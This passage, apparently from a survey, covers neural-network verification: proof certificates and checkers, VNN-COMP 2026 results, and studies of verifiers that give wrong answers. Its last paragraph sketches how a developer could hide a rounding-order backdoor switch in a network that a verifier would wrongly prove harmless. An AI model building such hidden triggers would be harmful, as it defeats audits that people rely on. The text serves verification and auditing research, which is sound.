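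*Verifying Integer Programming Results* (Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy, 2016) proposed VIPR, a similar format for mixed-integer programming. Each line gives an inequality and labels it as a weighted sum of earlier lines, a rounded version of one, or an assumption that opens a case. Another rule, "unsplitting", closes two cases that together cover all possibilities. For a ReLU, these would be the switch values s = 0 and s = 1. In one of the paper's examples, the assumption x₁ ≥ 1 and the constraint 3x₁ − 4x₂ ≤ 2 give x₂ ≥ ¼, which rounds up to x₂ ≥ 1. According to *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025), the open solver SCIP can write VIPR certificates, but they don't cover presolving, the simplification it performs before the search. Certificates can also be very large. In *Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory* (2026), the certificate for one problem would have exceeded 1 TB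 from a single run. Splitting the problem into 38 parts brought the total down to 14 GB, but no certificate covered the splitting itself.

### A certificate for the two-neuron network

The network from the previous section computes y = p − 2q, with p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(x − 0.5), for x between −1 and 1. The property is that y never reaches 0.6, so the certificate must show that y ≥ 0.6 is impossible. A tree with one split and two leaves is enough to show this.

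The leaves are the two cases that branch and bound used. If the first ReLU is inactive, y is at most 0, and if it is active, y is at most 0.5.

In the active case, y = x − 2q. Adding q ≥ 0 and q ≥ x − 0.5, each with weight 1, gives 2q ≥ x − 0.5, so y ≤ 0.5.

For a program to check the active leaf, every fact in it has to be an inequality with a weight:

| Inequality | Source | Weight |
|---|---|---|
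| p − x ≤ 0 | first ReLU active | 1 |
| x − q ≤ 0.5 | second ReLU | 1 |
| −q ≤ 0 | second ReLU | 1 |
| −p + 2q ≤ −0.6 | negated property | 1 |

The left sides add up to 0 and the right sides to −0.1. Any counterexample in this case would make 0 ≤ −0.1 true, so there is none. In the inactive leaf, adding p ≤ 0 with weight 1, −q ≤ 0 with weight 2 and the negated property with weight 1 gives 0 ≤ −0.6, so that leaf has no counterexample either.

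These weights are the Farkas multipliers. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, reduces the check to three tests: no weight is negative, every variable cancels, and the weighted right sides add up to less than 0. If the weight on −q ≤ 0 in the active leaf were 2, q would not cancel and the checker would reject the certificate.

The tree does not split the second ReLU, because both leaves use only facts that hold whether or not that ReLU is active. Neither leaf uses the limits −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 either. The certificate therefore proves that y stays below 0.6 for every real number x, which is more than the query required. An auditor could not have learned this from the answer UNSAT alone.

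### The Farkas lemma and proof trees

The Farkas lemma guarantees that suitable weights exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution. With d variables, at most d + 1 of the weights need to be non-zero. The active leaf has three variables and uses four weights.

Isac and colleagues added certificates to Marabou, a verifier that solves linear constraints with the simplex method and splits ReLUs into cases. Marabou stores its constraints as a table of equations A·V = 0, where V is the list of variables, and a lower limit l and upper limit u for each variable. For constraints in this form, the lemma states that exactly one of the following is true:

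- Some V with l ≤ V ≤ u satisfies A·V = 0.
- There is a list of weights w, one per equation, such that wᵀ·A·V < 0 for every V with l ≤ V ≤ u.

In the second case, w proves UNSAT, because a solution would make every equation, and so every weighted sum of them, equal 0.

Writing the example this way takes three helper variables. Two of them, t₁ and t₂, measure how far each ReLU's output exceeds its input, and can't be negative. The third, k, has 1 as both its lower and its upper limit and stands in for the constant:

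- p − x − t₁ = 0
- q − x + 0.5k − t₂ = 0
- p − 2q − y = 0

In the inactive case, the split sets the upper limit of p to 0. The weights (0, 0, 1) select the third equation, whose left side is then at most 0 − 0 − 0.6 = −0.6. In the active case, the split sets t₁ to 0. The weights (−1, 1, 1) give

−q − y + 0.5k + t₁ − t₂,

which is at most 0 − 0.6 + 0.5 + 0 − 0 = −0.1. The entire certificate is one split and six numbers. An equation can have a negative weight because multiplying it by −1 doesn't change its meaning. The limits need no stored weights, because the sign in front of each variable determines whether its lower or upper limit applies.

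Producing the weights takes little extra work, because the simplex method already adds multiples of equations together and Marabou only records them. The checker first confirms that the root of the tree matches the query. At each split, it confirms that the two branches are the two cases of a ReLU in the network and updates the limits. At each leaf, it computes the weighted sum. If rounding errors have made the weights at a leaf wrong, only that case remains unproved. Isac and colleagues propose giving that case to a more numerically reliable SMT solver and replacing the faulty leaf with the solver's proof.

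### Lemmas that tighten limits

Marabou also tightens the limits on variables as it searches, often thousands of times in one run. When a new limit follows from the equations alone, Marabou stores a single list of weights for deriving it from the limits given by the query and the splits. It overwrites this list whenever it finds a tighter limit, so the record stays small.

Other limits follow from the shape of the ReLU, and no weighted sum of equations can produce them. Marabou stores each of these limits as a lemma containing a proof of the earlier limit it was derived from and the name of the rule used. The checker must have all the permitted rules built in.

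In the example, a lemma can replace the split. The third equation gives p = y + 2q, and since y ≥ 0.6 and q ≥ 0, p is at least 0.6. A ReLU with a positive output is active, so t₁ = 0. The active case assumed the same thing, so the weights (−1, 1, 1) finish the proof and the inactive leaf is unnecessary. The certificate is shorter, but the checker must also support the rule "positive output means active", and a mistake in that rule could make it accept an invalid proof.

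### How much each format leaves to the checker

*Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* uses a format, the activation pattern tree, that stores only the cases. For the example, it would list "first ReLU inactive" and "first ReLU active", with no weights. The idea is that the leading branch-and-bound verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, all split queries this way, so they can write such a tree however they compute their bounds. The checker must then redo the arithmetic by building a linear or mixed-integer program for each leaf and running the commercial solver Gurobi to confirm that the program has no solution. An auditor who relies on the result must therefore also trust Gurobi. The paper suggests running several solvers as a safeguard.

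Picid, a verifier by Isac and colleagues, instead combines Marabou with a SAT solver and writes proofs in Alethe, a standard format for SMT solvers that several independent checkers can read. Each leaf becomes a clause. If A again means "the first ReLU is active", the inactive leaf proves the clause "A", the active leaf proves "¬A", and one logical step combines them into the empty clause. In a larger proof, the SAT solver's LRAT steps combine the clauses. Alethe requires a weight for every inequality as well as every equation, so the three numbers for the active leaf become eight. Lemmas also get longer because each rule about ReLUs becomes a series of logical steps.

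| Format | Stored for the active leaf | Work left to the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Activation pattern tree | the case | solve a linear or mixed-integer program |
| Marabou proof tree | the case and 3 weights | add up the equations and apply the limits |
| Alethe | a clause and 8 weights | add up the given inequalities and check the logic |

The same choice arises in SAT solving, where DRAT proofs require the checker to search and LRAT proofs don't. An auditor can often have both a short certificate and a simple checker, because another program can fill in the missing details. Tools already convert DRAT proofs to LRAT, and a solver that outputs Farkas multipliers could add them to an activation pattern tree. Nobody needs to trust these programs, because the checker examines everything they add.

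Some certificates have gaps. Picid tests each list of weights before writing it down. If the test fails, usually because of rounding, it marks the step as a "hole", a step without a proof. The checker then classes the whole proof as "holey" instead of valid or invalid. A holey proof shows that the property holds, provided that it also holds in the marked cases. An auditor can send those few cases to another solver, but should not count the proof as complete until they are settled. Philipp's format for the SMT solver z3 is stricter, because a step with a hole always fails the check. However, its checker only requires the steps that lead to the final contradiction to pass, so a hole anywhere else doesn't affect the result.

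### Why some certificates must be very long

Every SAT answer about a ReLU network has a short counterexample, but no format has a short certificate for every UNSAT answer unless NP equals coNP.

A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof, and in coNP if every "no" answer has one, where "short" means that the length grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Because verification is NP-complete, every problem in NP can be rewritten as a question about a ReLU network, with "no" becoming UNSAT. If every UNSAT answer had a short certificate, every "no" answer to a problem in NP would have one too, and NP and coNP would be the same. Most researchers doubt that they are, though nobody has ruled it out. If the researchers are right, then whatever the certificate format, some true properties have no short certificate.

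A proof tree is long when it has many leaves. Each leaf needs at most one weight per equation, but a network with n ReLUs can need up to 2ⁿ leaves. Stronger rules can shorten particular proofs, as cutting planes do for the pigeonhole problem and the lemma does for the two-neuron network. Under the same assumption, though, no set of quickly checkable rules can shorten them all.

This matters less in practice because a solver writes its certificate during the search, so the certificate is mostly a record of work already done. The solver would generally time out on queries whose certificates are impossibly long. Storage is the more practical limit, as the terabyte estimate for VIPR shows.

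### What an accepted certificate still depends on

When a checker accepts a certificate, it establishes that a particular list of constraints has no solution. The conclusion that the network has the property being checked also depends on the trusted base: the checker's logic and arithmetic, the parser that reads the files, the encoding of the network as constraints, and the statement of the property.

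Philipp found that lrat-check, a checker for LRAT proofs, accepts the empty clause even when the hints don't lead to a contradiction or when there are no hints. It can therefore approve an invalid proof that a satisfiable formula has no solution.

Rounding errors matter most when the margin is small. The active leaf of the example ends in 0 ≤ −0.1, a margin far larger than ordinary rounding errors. If the threshold were 0.5000000001 instead of 0.6, the margin would be one ten-billionth, and errors accumulated over thousands of neurons could exceed it. Checkers can avoid the problem by computing with exact fractions.

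The parser in the checker drat-trim reads a number with a leading zero in base 8, so −010 becomes −8. Philipp found that the checker therefore treats "variable 10 is false" as "variable 8 is false" and reports a contradiction where there isn't one.

Errors in the encoding are harder to notice because the certificate can still be valid. Suppose a developer claims that the two-neuron network never reaches 0.4, when in fact it reaches 0.5 at x = 0.5. If the verifier wrongly calculates that p is at most 0.3 and includes this limit in the constraints, y can't exceed 0.3, and a valid certificate will "prove" the false claim. Any limit that a verifier calculates before it starts recording its proof carries this risk. In the version of Marabou that Isac and colleagues tested, the proof did not cover preprocessing. Philipp describes another solver, Sundance, that ignores commands to withdraw an earlier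 assumption, so it can write a correct proof about a different problem from the one in its input.

The sample proof in the paper on Picid makes a subtler mistake by describing a ReLU as either active or inactive but not both, even though both descriptions fit when the neuron's total is exactly 0. Taken literally, this assumption excludes inputs that the network accepts. The sample proof uses only the true part of the assumption, that at least one description fits, but a checker would also accept steps based on the false part, that both never fit.

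### What a formally verified checker removes

A formally verified checker comes with a computer-checked proof that it accepts only valid certificates. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, built one for Marabou's proof trees using Imandra, a system for writing programs and proving theorems about them. They proved that if the checker accepts a tree, the query has no solution.

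The proof works up from the leaves. A leaf's weighted sum cannot be negative at a solution, and the checker has confirmed that the sum is negative everywhere within the limits, so the leaf has no solution. At a split, any solution must belong to one of the two branches, so if neither branch has one, the query above them has none either. The proof doesn't need the harder half of the Farkas lemma, that suitable weights always exist, because the checker rejects any certificate with missing weights.

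Because of the theorem, the auditor no longer has to trust the checker's logic, but does have to trust Imandra, the parser, the encoding and the property. Imandra computes with exact numbers, which avoids rounding errors. The checker ran more slowly than the original, and it doesn't support lemmas based on the shape of the ReLU, so Desmartin and colleagues had to switch these off in Marabou. The checker could handle the two-leaf certificate for the example, but not the shorter version that uses the lemma.

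A theorem about a program may not cover everything the program does. In an early version of one of Philipp's verified checkers, swapping two commands at the end made the program print "verified" for every proof it had rejected. The altered program still passed verification because the theorem didn't cover the printed message. Philipp then extended the verification to the code that decides which message to print.

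Compilers are another possible source of error. Szeider wrote a verified checker in Lean, a system similar to Imandra. The checker runs as compiled code, so its users have to trust Lean's compiler. Szeider also built a version that avoids this risk by having Lean's small core program check every step, but that version timed out on all except the three smallest of eleven test problems about graphs.

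Proofs can cover the encoding too. For several combinatorial problems, Szeider proved in Lean that if the constraints have no solution, neither does the original problem. A similar theorem for neural networks would have to connect the file of weights to the equations that the checker reads. People would then mainly have to judge the property itself, including whether 0.6 was the right threshold, which a proof cannot establish.

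## Benchmarks and competitions: how large a network can be verified

A certificate can exist only for a query that a verifier has settled. Worst-case theory is a poor guide to which queries verifiers can settle in practice, so researchers run their tools on shared sets of queries called benchmarks. Since 2020 the main source of such results has been VNN-COMP, a competition whose organizers run every tool on the same queries.

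### From general solvers to specialized tools

Isac and colleagues cite two early papers by Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella. The first, from 2010, used abstraction refinement, in which a verifier analyzes a simplified version of the network that allows all of the real network's behaviors and more. If the simplified version breaks the property but the real network doesn't, the verifier adds detail and repeats the analysis. The second, *Challenging SMT Solvers to Verify Neural Networks* (2012), applied general solvers to the problem.

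In 2017 Katz and colleagues used Reluplex on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, which have 300 neurons each. VNN-COMP still includes these networks, with four properties checked on all 45 of them and six more on one network each, for a total of 186 queries. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original run times ranged from seconds to days, and some queries never finished. In 2026 the limit was 116 seconds per query, and three tools solved all 186, with 139 UNSAT and 47 SAT answers. One of them, PyRAT, proved each of the first 46 queries in under three seconds, excluding startup time.

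Also in 2017, Tjeng and colleagues showed that an existing MIP solver could handle digit classifiers with thousands of ReLUs. Both projects relied on linear programs or closely related procedures. Solving a linear program takes a long series of steps, each dependent on the last, so a graphics processor can't speed it up much. Bound propagation consists mostly of multiplying matrices, which a graphics processor can do for many cases at once. The bounds may be weaker than those from a linear program, so the verifier may have to examine more cases, but it examines them much faster.

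The move to graphics processors is recent. Teams at VNN-COMP choose between cloud machines that cost the same to rent, some with a graphics processor and others with more CPU cores instead. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) reports that the tools in second to fifth place all ran on the machine without a graphics processor. Marabou, whose team included two of Reluplex's creators, came third. By 2026 Marabou was no longer taking part, and the top eight tools all ran on machines with a graphics processor, although NNV, in fifth place, used it for only one of its methods.

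The PyRAT team switched machines between 2025 and 2026. On a benchmark of networks that run parts of computer systems, such as database indexes, the number of queries the tool solved rose from 40 to 163 out of 194. The change of machine can't account for the whole improvement, because the team changed other things too and the tool did slightly worse on a benchmark of small transformers.

NeuralSAT, which came fourth in 2026, still uses clause learning. It follows the design of an SMT solver but replaces the exact arithmetic procedure with one based on bounds.

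### The rules in 2026

VNN-COMP 2026 had 24 benchmarks in its main ("regular") track, with 467 networks and 3,373 queries. The networks label photographs and traffic signs, detect malware, steer drones, predict when aircraft parts will wear out, and plan power flow through a grid. The smallest have a few hundred parameters, and the largest, an image classifier called VGGNet16, has 138 million.

Whoever proposes a benchmark sets the time limit for each query, and the limits for one benchmark normally total at most six hours. Limits in the regular track averaged about 141 seconds, ranging from 20 seconds for small sentence classifiers to an average of 20 minutes for VGGNet16.

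A correct answer, whether SAT or UNSAT, earns 10 points, a timeout earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 150. The organizers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, for a maximum total of 2,400.

| Tool | Score | Queries settled | SAT | UNSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 1,182 | 1,982 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 1,161 | 1,947 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 1,093 | 1,586 |
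| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 998 | 1,639 |
| SuperSimple (9th) | 665.3 | 1,551 | 1,007 | 544 |

The score is a poor measure of how much a tool can verify, because the best tool on a benchmark gets 100 even if it fails on many queries. On one benchmark the winner got 100 after settling only 38 of 60 queries. Overall it settled 94% of the queries. Almost a third of all queries came from the sentence classifiers, which have 30 inputs and a single hidden layer of 128 ReLUs, and the winner settled every one of these. Excluding that benchmark, it settled 91%.

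α,β-CROWN lost most of its missing points on the small transformers. ACT, which finished tenth overall, reported a proof for all 200 of those queries, and nobody had a counterexample to set against any of them.

### A deliberately simple tool and one written by AI

Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organizers, entered SuperSimple to see how much a basic method can do. SuperSimple first attacks the network to find a counterexample. If that fails, it runs bound propagation and returns "unknown" when the bounds are too weak. It never splits a query into cases and ran on the machine without a graphics processor.

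SuperSimple still settled 1,551 queries, about half as many as the winner. It found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982. Most of what the sophisticated tools add is therefore proofs. Proofs are harder to produce, and an auditor can't replace them as easily as counterexamples, which anyone can look for by running an attack.

Some of these results depend on how the proposers chose their queries. SuperSimple proved nothing on two benchmarks of photographs, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, because their proposers had removed the images that plain bound propagation could settle. On the malware benchmark, it settled 149 of 150 queries. One of Kaulen's aims was to identify benchmarks that, like the malware one, have become so easy that they no longer separate good tools from weak ones.

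Vibecheck came second in its first year. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University made it in two months using Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. The model Claude Opus 4.8 wrote most of it. Vibecheck got the top score on 15 of the 24 benchmarks, often tied with other tools, and Ladner and colleagues record no wrong answers for it. It combines others' published methods, including the slope tuning from α,β-CROWN, with a GPU branch-and-bound program that Wehbe and Bak think may be new.

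α,β-CROWN rests on a series of papers that began in 2018, so a near match in two months is a large saving of effort. Bak also had a long head start: he had built an earlier verifier, nnenum, and has helped to organize the competition for years. Even so, an auditor who wants a second verifier to cross-check the first can now get one far more cheaply. Reading the code of such a tool is a weak basis for trusting it, particularly if its makers wrote little of that code themselves, and this makes a certificate more useful.

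### Little change at the top since 2025

The 2025 competition had 16 regular benchmarks, so the highest possible score was 1,600. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report scores of 1566.9 for α,β-CROWN, 1430.2 for NeuralSAT and 1228.4 for PyRAT. The winner's total rose by almost 800 points in 2026, mainly because there were eight more benchmarks, but it stayed at about 98% of the maximum.

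Comparing individual benchmarks is more informative. The table gives the number of queries settled, and its third column gives the number of input values that can vary.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | α,β-CROWN, 2025 | α,β-CROWN, 2026 | PyRAT, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone stability | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 8 of 80 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 | 186 of 186 | 186 of 186 |
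| Small transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 | 123 of 200 | 70 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 | 160 of 200 | 119 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 | 177 of 200 | 110 of 200 |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 15 of 18 |

The winner's results clearly improved on CIFAR-100 but barely changed elsewhere. Many of the queries change from year to year, so a difference of two or three isn't meaningful. The bigger change in 2026 was that there were more strong tools. The runner-up settled 138 fewer queries than the winner in 2025 but only 56 fewer in 2026, when there were more queries to settle.

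The 2026 edition also widened the range of questions. A new version of VNN-LIB, the competition's file format for properties, can describe several networks or several runs of the same network. Queries can therefore test whether a network is monotonic, meaning that raising a certain input never lowers the output. A secondary track included 50 monotonicity queries about the ACAS Xu networks, and the answer to all 50 was SAT.

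### What makes a query hard

The table is ordered by network size, but larger networks were not always harder to verify. PyRAT settled 15 of the 18 queries about a network with 138 million parameters, but only 8 of the 80 about a network with 275 parameters. All eight were counterexamples, and PyRAT missed four others. The remaining 68 properties in that benchmark hold, and only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of them.

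The difficulty of a query depends partly on the size of its input set, since a wider set lets more ReLUs change state. The VGGNet16 queries start with changes to a single pixel, while the drone queries concern whether a controller is stable throughout a ring-shaped region of the drone's possible states. Another benchmark has image classifiers with up to 7.4 million parameters, but its queries cover camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimeter, and the winner settled 99 of the 100.

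The number of inputs also matters. If a network has only two inputs, a verifier can ignore the neurons and cut the input set into small boxes, each with much tighter bounds. Halving both ranges ten times gives about a million boxes, which a graphics processor can handle. A CIFAR-100 image has 3,072 input values, so halving each range once would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes, a number with 925 digits. The small number of inputs helps explain why five tools settled all 32 queries on a benchmark whose networks have two inputs and up to 67 million parameters. Many of those parameters are also zero, which makes the parameter count even less meaningful.

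Unstable ReLUs, the ones that can be either active or inactive within the input set, are the most direct cause of difficulty. The ReluSplitter benchmark demonstrates this by rewriting networks so that they compute exactly the same function with more unstable neurons. A small example shows how this is possible. Suppose a neuron's total z always lies between 1 and 3. The neuron is stable and simply outputs z, but the formula

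2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z)

also equals z, and both of its ReLUs are unstable. At z = 2 the true output is 2, while the triangle relaxation allows up to 2.5. The rewritten network needs more splitting even though nothing about its behavior has changed. The two leading tools settled all 120 queries on this benchmark in 2026. PyRAT managed 94.

The type of neuron also affects whether a network can be verified. One benchmark consists of binarized traffic-sign classifiers with up to 1.8 million parameters. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of its 45 queries, but no tool proved any property. A binarized neuron's output jumps between two values, which leaves little slope to tune, and none of the teams describes its tool as built for such networks.

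### Training networks to be verifiable

Developers can make a network easier to verify by using certified training. During training, the program computes bounds on the network's outputs and penalizes the network whenever those bounds allow a wrong label. The resulting networks should be about as easy to verify as networks of their size can be.

Kaulen trained six image classifiers this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The networks have seven layers and take images of 32 × 32 or 64 × 64 pixels, far smaller than the 224 × 224 pixel images that VGGNet16 takes. Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 timed out, and these alone took nearly 35 days of computing time.

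| Images and allowed change | Network | Labeled correctly | Proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

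The CIFAR-10 networks trained for changes of 8/255 had far fewer timeouts than those trained for 2/255, even though larger changes to an image normally make a query harder. Training for larger changes probably made these networks simpler functions. It also lowered their accuracy, to about 57%. Widening the network more than doubled the timeouts at 2/255 but made no difference at 8/255, so the effect of size varies even among networks of one design.

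Because some images timed out, an auditor also could not tell from the first two rows which network is more robust. The standard network was proved robust on 66.04% of images and the wide one on 60.28%. If every image that timed out were in fact robust, the standard network would reach 72.62% and the wide one 74.61%.

The winner settled every query about VGGNet16, which has 138 million parameters, though there were only 18. These results are evidence that a verifier can process a network of that size and prove some narrow properties of it, but not that it could do the same for 10,000 images when every pixel can change.

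### Why the results may flatter the tools

A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it, and teams have little reason to vote for one their tool can't read. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026. The field is small, and six of the nine organizers also belong to teams that entered a tool. Outsiders can check the ranking because the organizers publish the queries, results and scoring scripts, but they can't tell from it how the tools would do on queries that nobody in the field had picked.

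Sasaki, in *ARCH-COMP26 AINNCS*, acknowledges the same problem in a related competition, where compromises over the choice of benchmarks may have favored some tools.

Proposers also simplify networks so that verifiers can handle them. For the transformer benchmark, they used fewer layers and attention heads and replaced one type of layer with one that is easier to verify. For an object detector, they replaced the main part of the network with a much smaller one. These changes are sensible if the aim is to encourage research, but they mean the verified network is often not one anybody would deploy.

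Competitions also differ from audits in how much tuning is possible. Teams must fix their settings before they see the final queries, but they know the benchmarks in advance and can choose different settings for each. The NNV team, for example, tailors its method to each benchmark. An auditor with an unfamiliar network has no such settings to start from. NeuralSAT's developers say their tool needs no tuning, so the 2,637 queries it settled may be a better guide to what an auditor could expect than the winner's 3,164. Kaulen offers the result of SuperSimple, which settled 46% of the queries, as an indication of what non-experts can achieve.

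The organizers want to reduce tuning and add benchmarks designed to track progress over time, as they already did in 2025. The rules currently don't require a certificate for an UNSAT answer, so users have to take the winner's 1,982 UNSAT answers on trust.

Most of the queries also concern only the outputs a network computes from a given set of inputs. But when a network steers a vehicle, its outputs affect its next input, and small errors can build up over many steps. Sasaki's competition covers such systems separately, because a property of the network alone doesn't determine how the whole system behaves.

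Neural network verifiers mostly analyze a network as a mathematical formula, but the deployed system is a program that rounds its numbers and may contain ordinary bugs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* introduces a benchmark of 912 verification problems written in C and tests eight general software verifiers on it. The problems cover single functions, layers and whole networks. The largest network has 170,000 parameters, about 1/800 as many as VGGNet16.

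## Fault-finding studies: when verifiers give wrong answers

Anyone who accepts an UNSAT answer without checking it needs to know how often such answers are wrong. This error rate is hard to measure because, for most queries, the only evidence about the right answer comes from other verifiers. Researchers therefore build queries whose answers they already know, or run many tools on the same queries and look for contradictions. Some have also designed networks to fool a verifier.

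### Queries with a known answer

Most verifiers begin with a quick attack and start proving only if the attack finds nothing, so a counterexample that is easy to find leaves the proving part of the tool untested. *SoundnessBench* (2024) uses counterexamples that attacks miss. It trains networks to give wrong outputs on certain inputs chosen in advance while behaving correctly on most other inputs. It contains 206 of these planted counterexamples, and any tool that returns UNSAT for a query with one of them is wrong. The benchmark exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. Huan Zhang, a co-author of the paper, co-leads the α,β-CROWN team.

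VNN-COMP 2026 included a related benchmark with 60 queries on two networks. SuperSimple, which looks for counterexamples only by attacking the network, found none. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples and proved 14 properties, but got the remaining query wrong, its only error in the regular track (Ladner et al.). Because of the penalty, it lost first place on a benchmark its own team had proposed to Vibecheck, which settled 53 queries with no errors. NeuralSAT got eight queries wrong.

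Edoardo Manino's SAT ReLU benchmark turns logical formulas into neural networks, as the NP-hardness proofs do. A query has a counterexample exactly when its formula is satisfiable, so the formula's known satisfiability gives the correct answer.

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* describes how to generate such formulas for a similar set of networks. For a satisfiable formula, the generator picks an assignment and adds random clauses that don't contradict it. For an unsatisfiable one, it starts with the contradictory clauses "a" and "¬a", then repeatedly replaces a clause with two longer ones, adding "or b" to one copy and "or ¬b" to the other. Two replacements can give the four clauses "a or b", "a or ¬b", "¬a or b" and "¬a or ¬b", which no assignment satisfies. After many replacements, the contradiction is hard for a solver to find, but the formula is still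 unsatisfiable by construction.

The 2026 competition used 100 of these networks, half of which had a counterexample. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright, a tool from the University of Kent, answered every query correctly. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, got one wrong and SuperSimple got 14 wrong. Ladner and colleagues do not explain SuperSimple's errors, but rounding is a plausible cause. When the formula is satisfiable, the network's output reaches the threshold of 1 exactly and never passes it, so an upper bound that is too low by one rounding error would produce a false UNSAT.

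A perfect score on such a benchmark is weak evidence that a tool is sound. NeuralSAT answered all 100 of these queries correctly but got 94 others wrong in the same competition. The SAT ReLU networks have a single hidden layer, so they exercise only a small part of a verifier's code.

### Wrong answers at VNN-COMP

The organizers publish how many of each tool's results were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Kaulen and colleagues scored the 2025 results twice, once requiring a counterexample to violate the property exactly and once allowing a tolerance of one millionth.

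| Tool | 2025, exact | 2025, with tolerance | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | – | – | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 14 |
| ACT | – | – | 10 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |

(A dash means that the tool did not take part.)

These counts combine false UNSAT answers, which an auditor can't easily detect, with SAT answers whose counterexample fails when someone runs the network on it.

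Agate's 955 errors are probably mostly harmless. Its developer, David Shriver, reports that a last-minute bug in the code that processes counterexamples made them invalid, and that he has since fixed it. The bug may not explain all the errors, because at least 14 concern properties that α,β-CROWN proved. If those proofs are right, Agate had no valid counterexample for the bug to corrupt in those cases.

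NeuralSAT's 94 errors are more worrying. The sentence classifiers account for 86 of them, and 418 of the 1,080 properties for those classifiers hold. NeuralSAT correctly proved 390 of the 418, which leaves 28 on which it could have wrongly reported a violation. At least 58 of the errors were therefore on queries that do have a counterexample. For these, NeuralSAT returned either UNSAT or SAT with a counterexample that failed the check, but the published totals don't separate the two.

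Ladner and colleagues do not explain these errors, or nnenum's 54 on the same benchmark. The reports for both years list the same version of NeuralSAT's code. If that is accurate, the stricter check on counterexamples in 2026 may account for part of the increase.

### What the scoring rule misses

Under VNN-COMP's rules, a tool loses points for a false UNSAT only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. If every tool misses the counterexample, the false answer earns the same 10 points as a real proof. Even when a benchmark's author knows the right answer, the organizers have so far said only that they will explore using it for scoring.

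With 10 points for a correct answer and a penalty of 150 for a wrong one, guessing UNSAT raises a verifier's expected score whenever the chance of being caught is below 1 in 16. That chance is small on benchmarks whose proposers have already removed the queries with easy counterexamples. The proposers of the small-transformer benchmark ran an attack with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts on each image and dropped every image on which it succeeded. They warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to reveal soundness problems.

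On this benchmark, ACT reported a proof for all 200 queries, which earned it the full 100 points, compared with 61.5 for α,β-CROWN. ACT's results on other benchmarks give reason to doubt these answers, though they may all be correct. It proved 35 properties on the CIFAR-100 image classifiers, compared with 127 for α,β-CROWN, and only one of the 50 that hold on SAT ReLU. A certificate for each of the 200 answers would resolve the doubt.

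Under the rule, a tool can get credit for answers that aren't proofs. SobolBox, from the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, evaluates the network at many points spread over the input set and then searches near the most extreme outputs for more extreme ones. If the range of outputs it has found contains no violation, it returns UNSAT. Its developer, Sarthak Das, acknowledges that these answers are unsound, because an unsampled input could break the property. In 2026 the organizers nevertheless counted 204 of its UNSAT answers as correct. On a benchmark of image generators, they credited it with nine, one more than any other tool, but also recorded two errors.

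Comparing a verifier's bounds with real runs of the network takes little compute and catches some false proofs. ACT has this check built in. If a verifier calculates that a neuron never exceeds 0.3 and the neuron outputs 0.5 on some sample input, the bound is wrong. The check can find such errors even when no one can find a counterexample to the property. However, if every value stays within its bounds on the sampled inputs, the bounds could still be wrong for other inputs.

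### When the program rounds and the model does not

A bug-free verifier can also mislead its user, because the deployed program rounds after each operation and the formula the verifier checks does not. For example, a common 32-bit number format keeps 24 binary digits, so it can store 16,777,216 (2²⁴) but rounds 16,777,217 down to the same value.

Suppose a neuron adds 16,777,216, then 1, then −16,777,216. The exact total is 1. A program that adds the terms in this order gets 0, because the 1 is lost to rounding in the first addition, while a program that adds the two large numbers first gets 1. ONNX, the competition's standard file format for networks, does not necessarily fix the order of operations, so both programs can faithfully implement the same file.

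A dishonest developer could use this as a switch. Let g be a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly an image contains a secret pattern, and let a neuron compute ReLU(g − t). In exact arithmetic t is 1, so the neuron always outputs 0 and a verifier can correctly prove that the pattern has no effect. In the program that computes t = 0, the neuron outputs g, which the developer can connect to any misbehavior.

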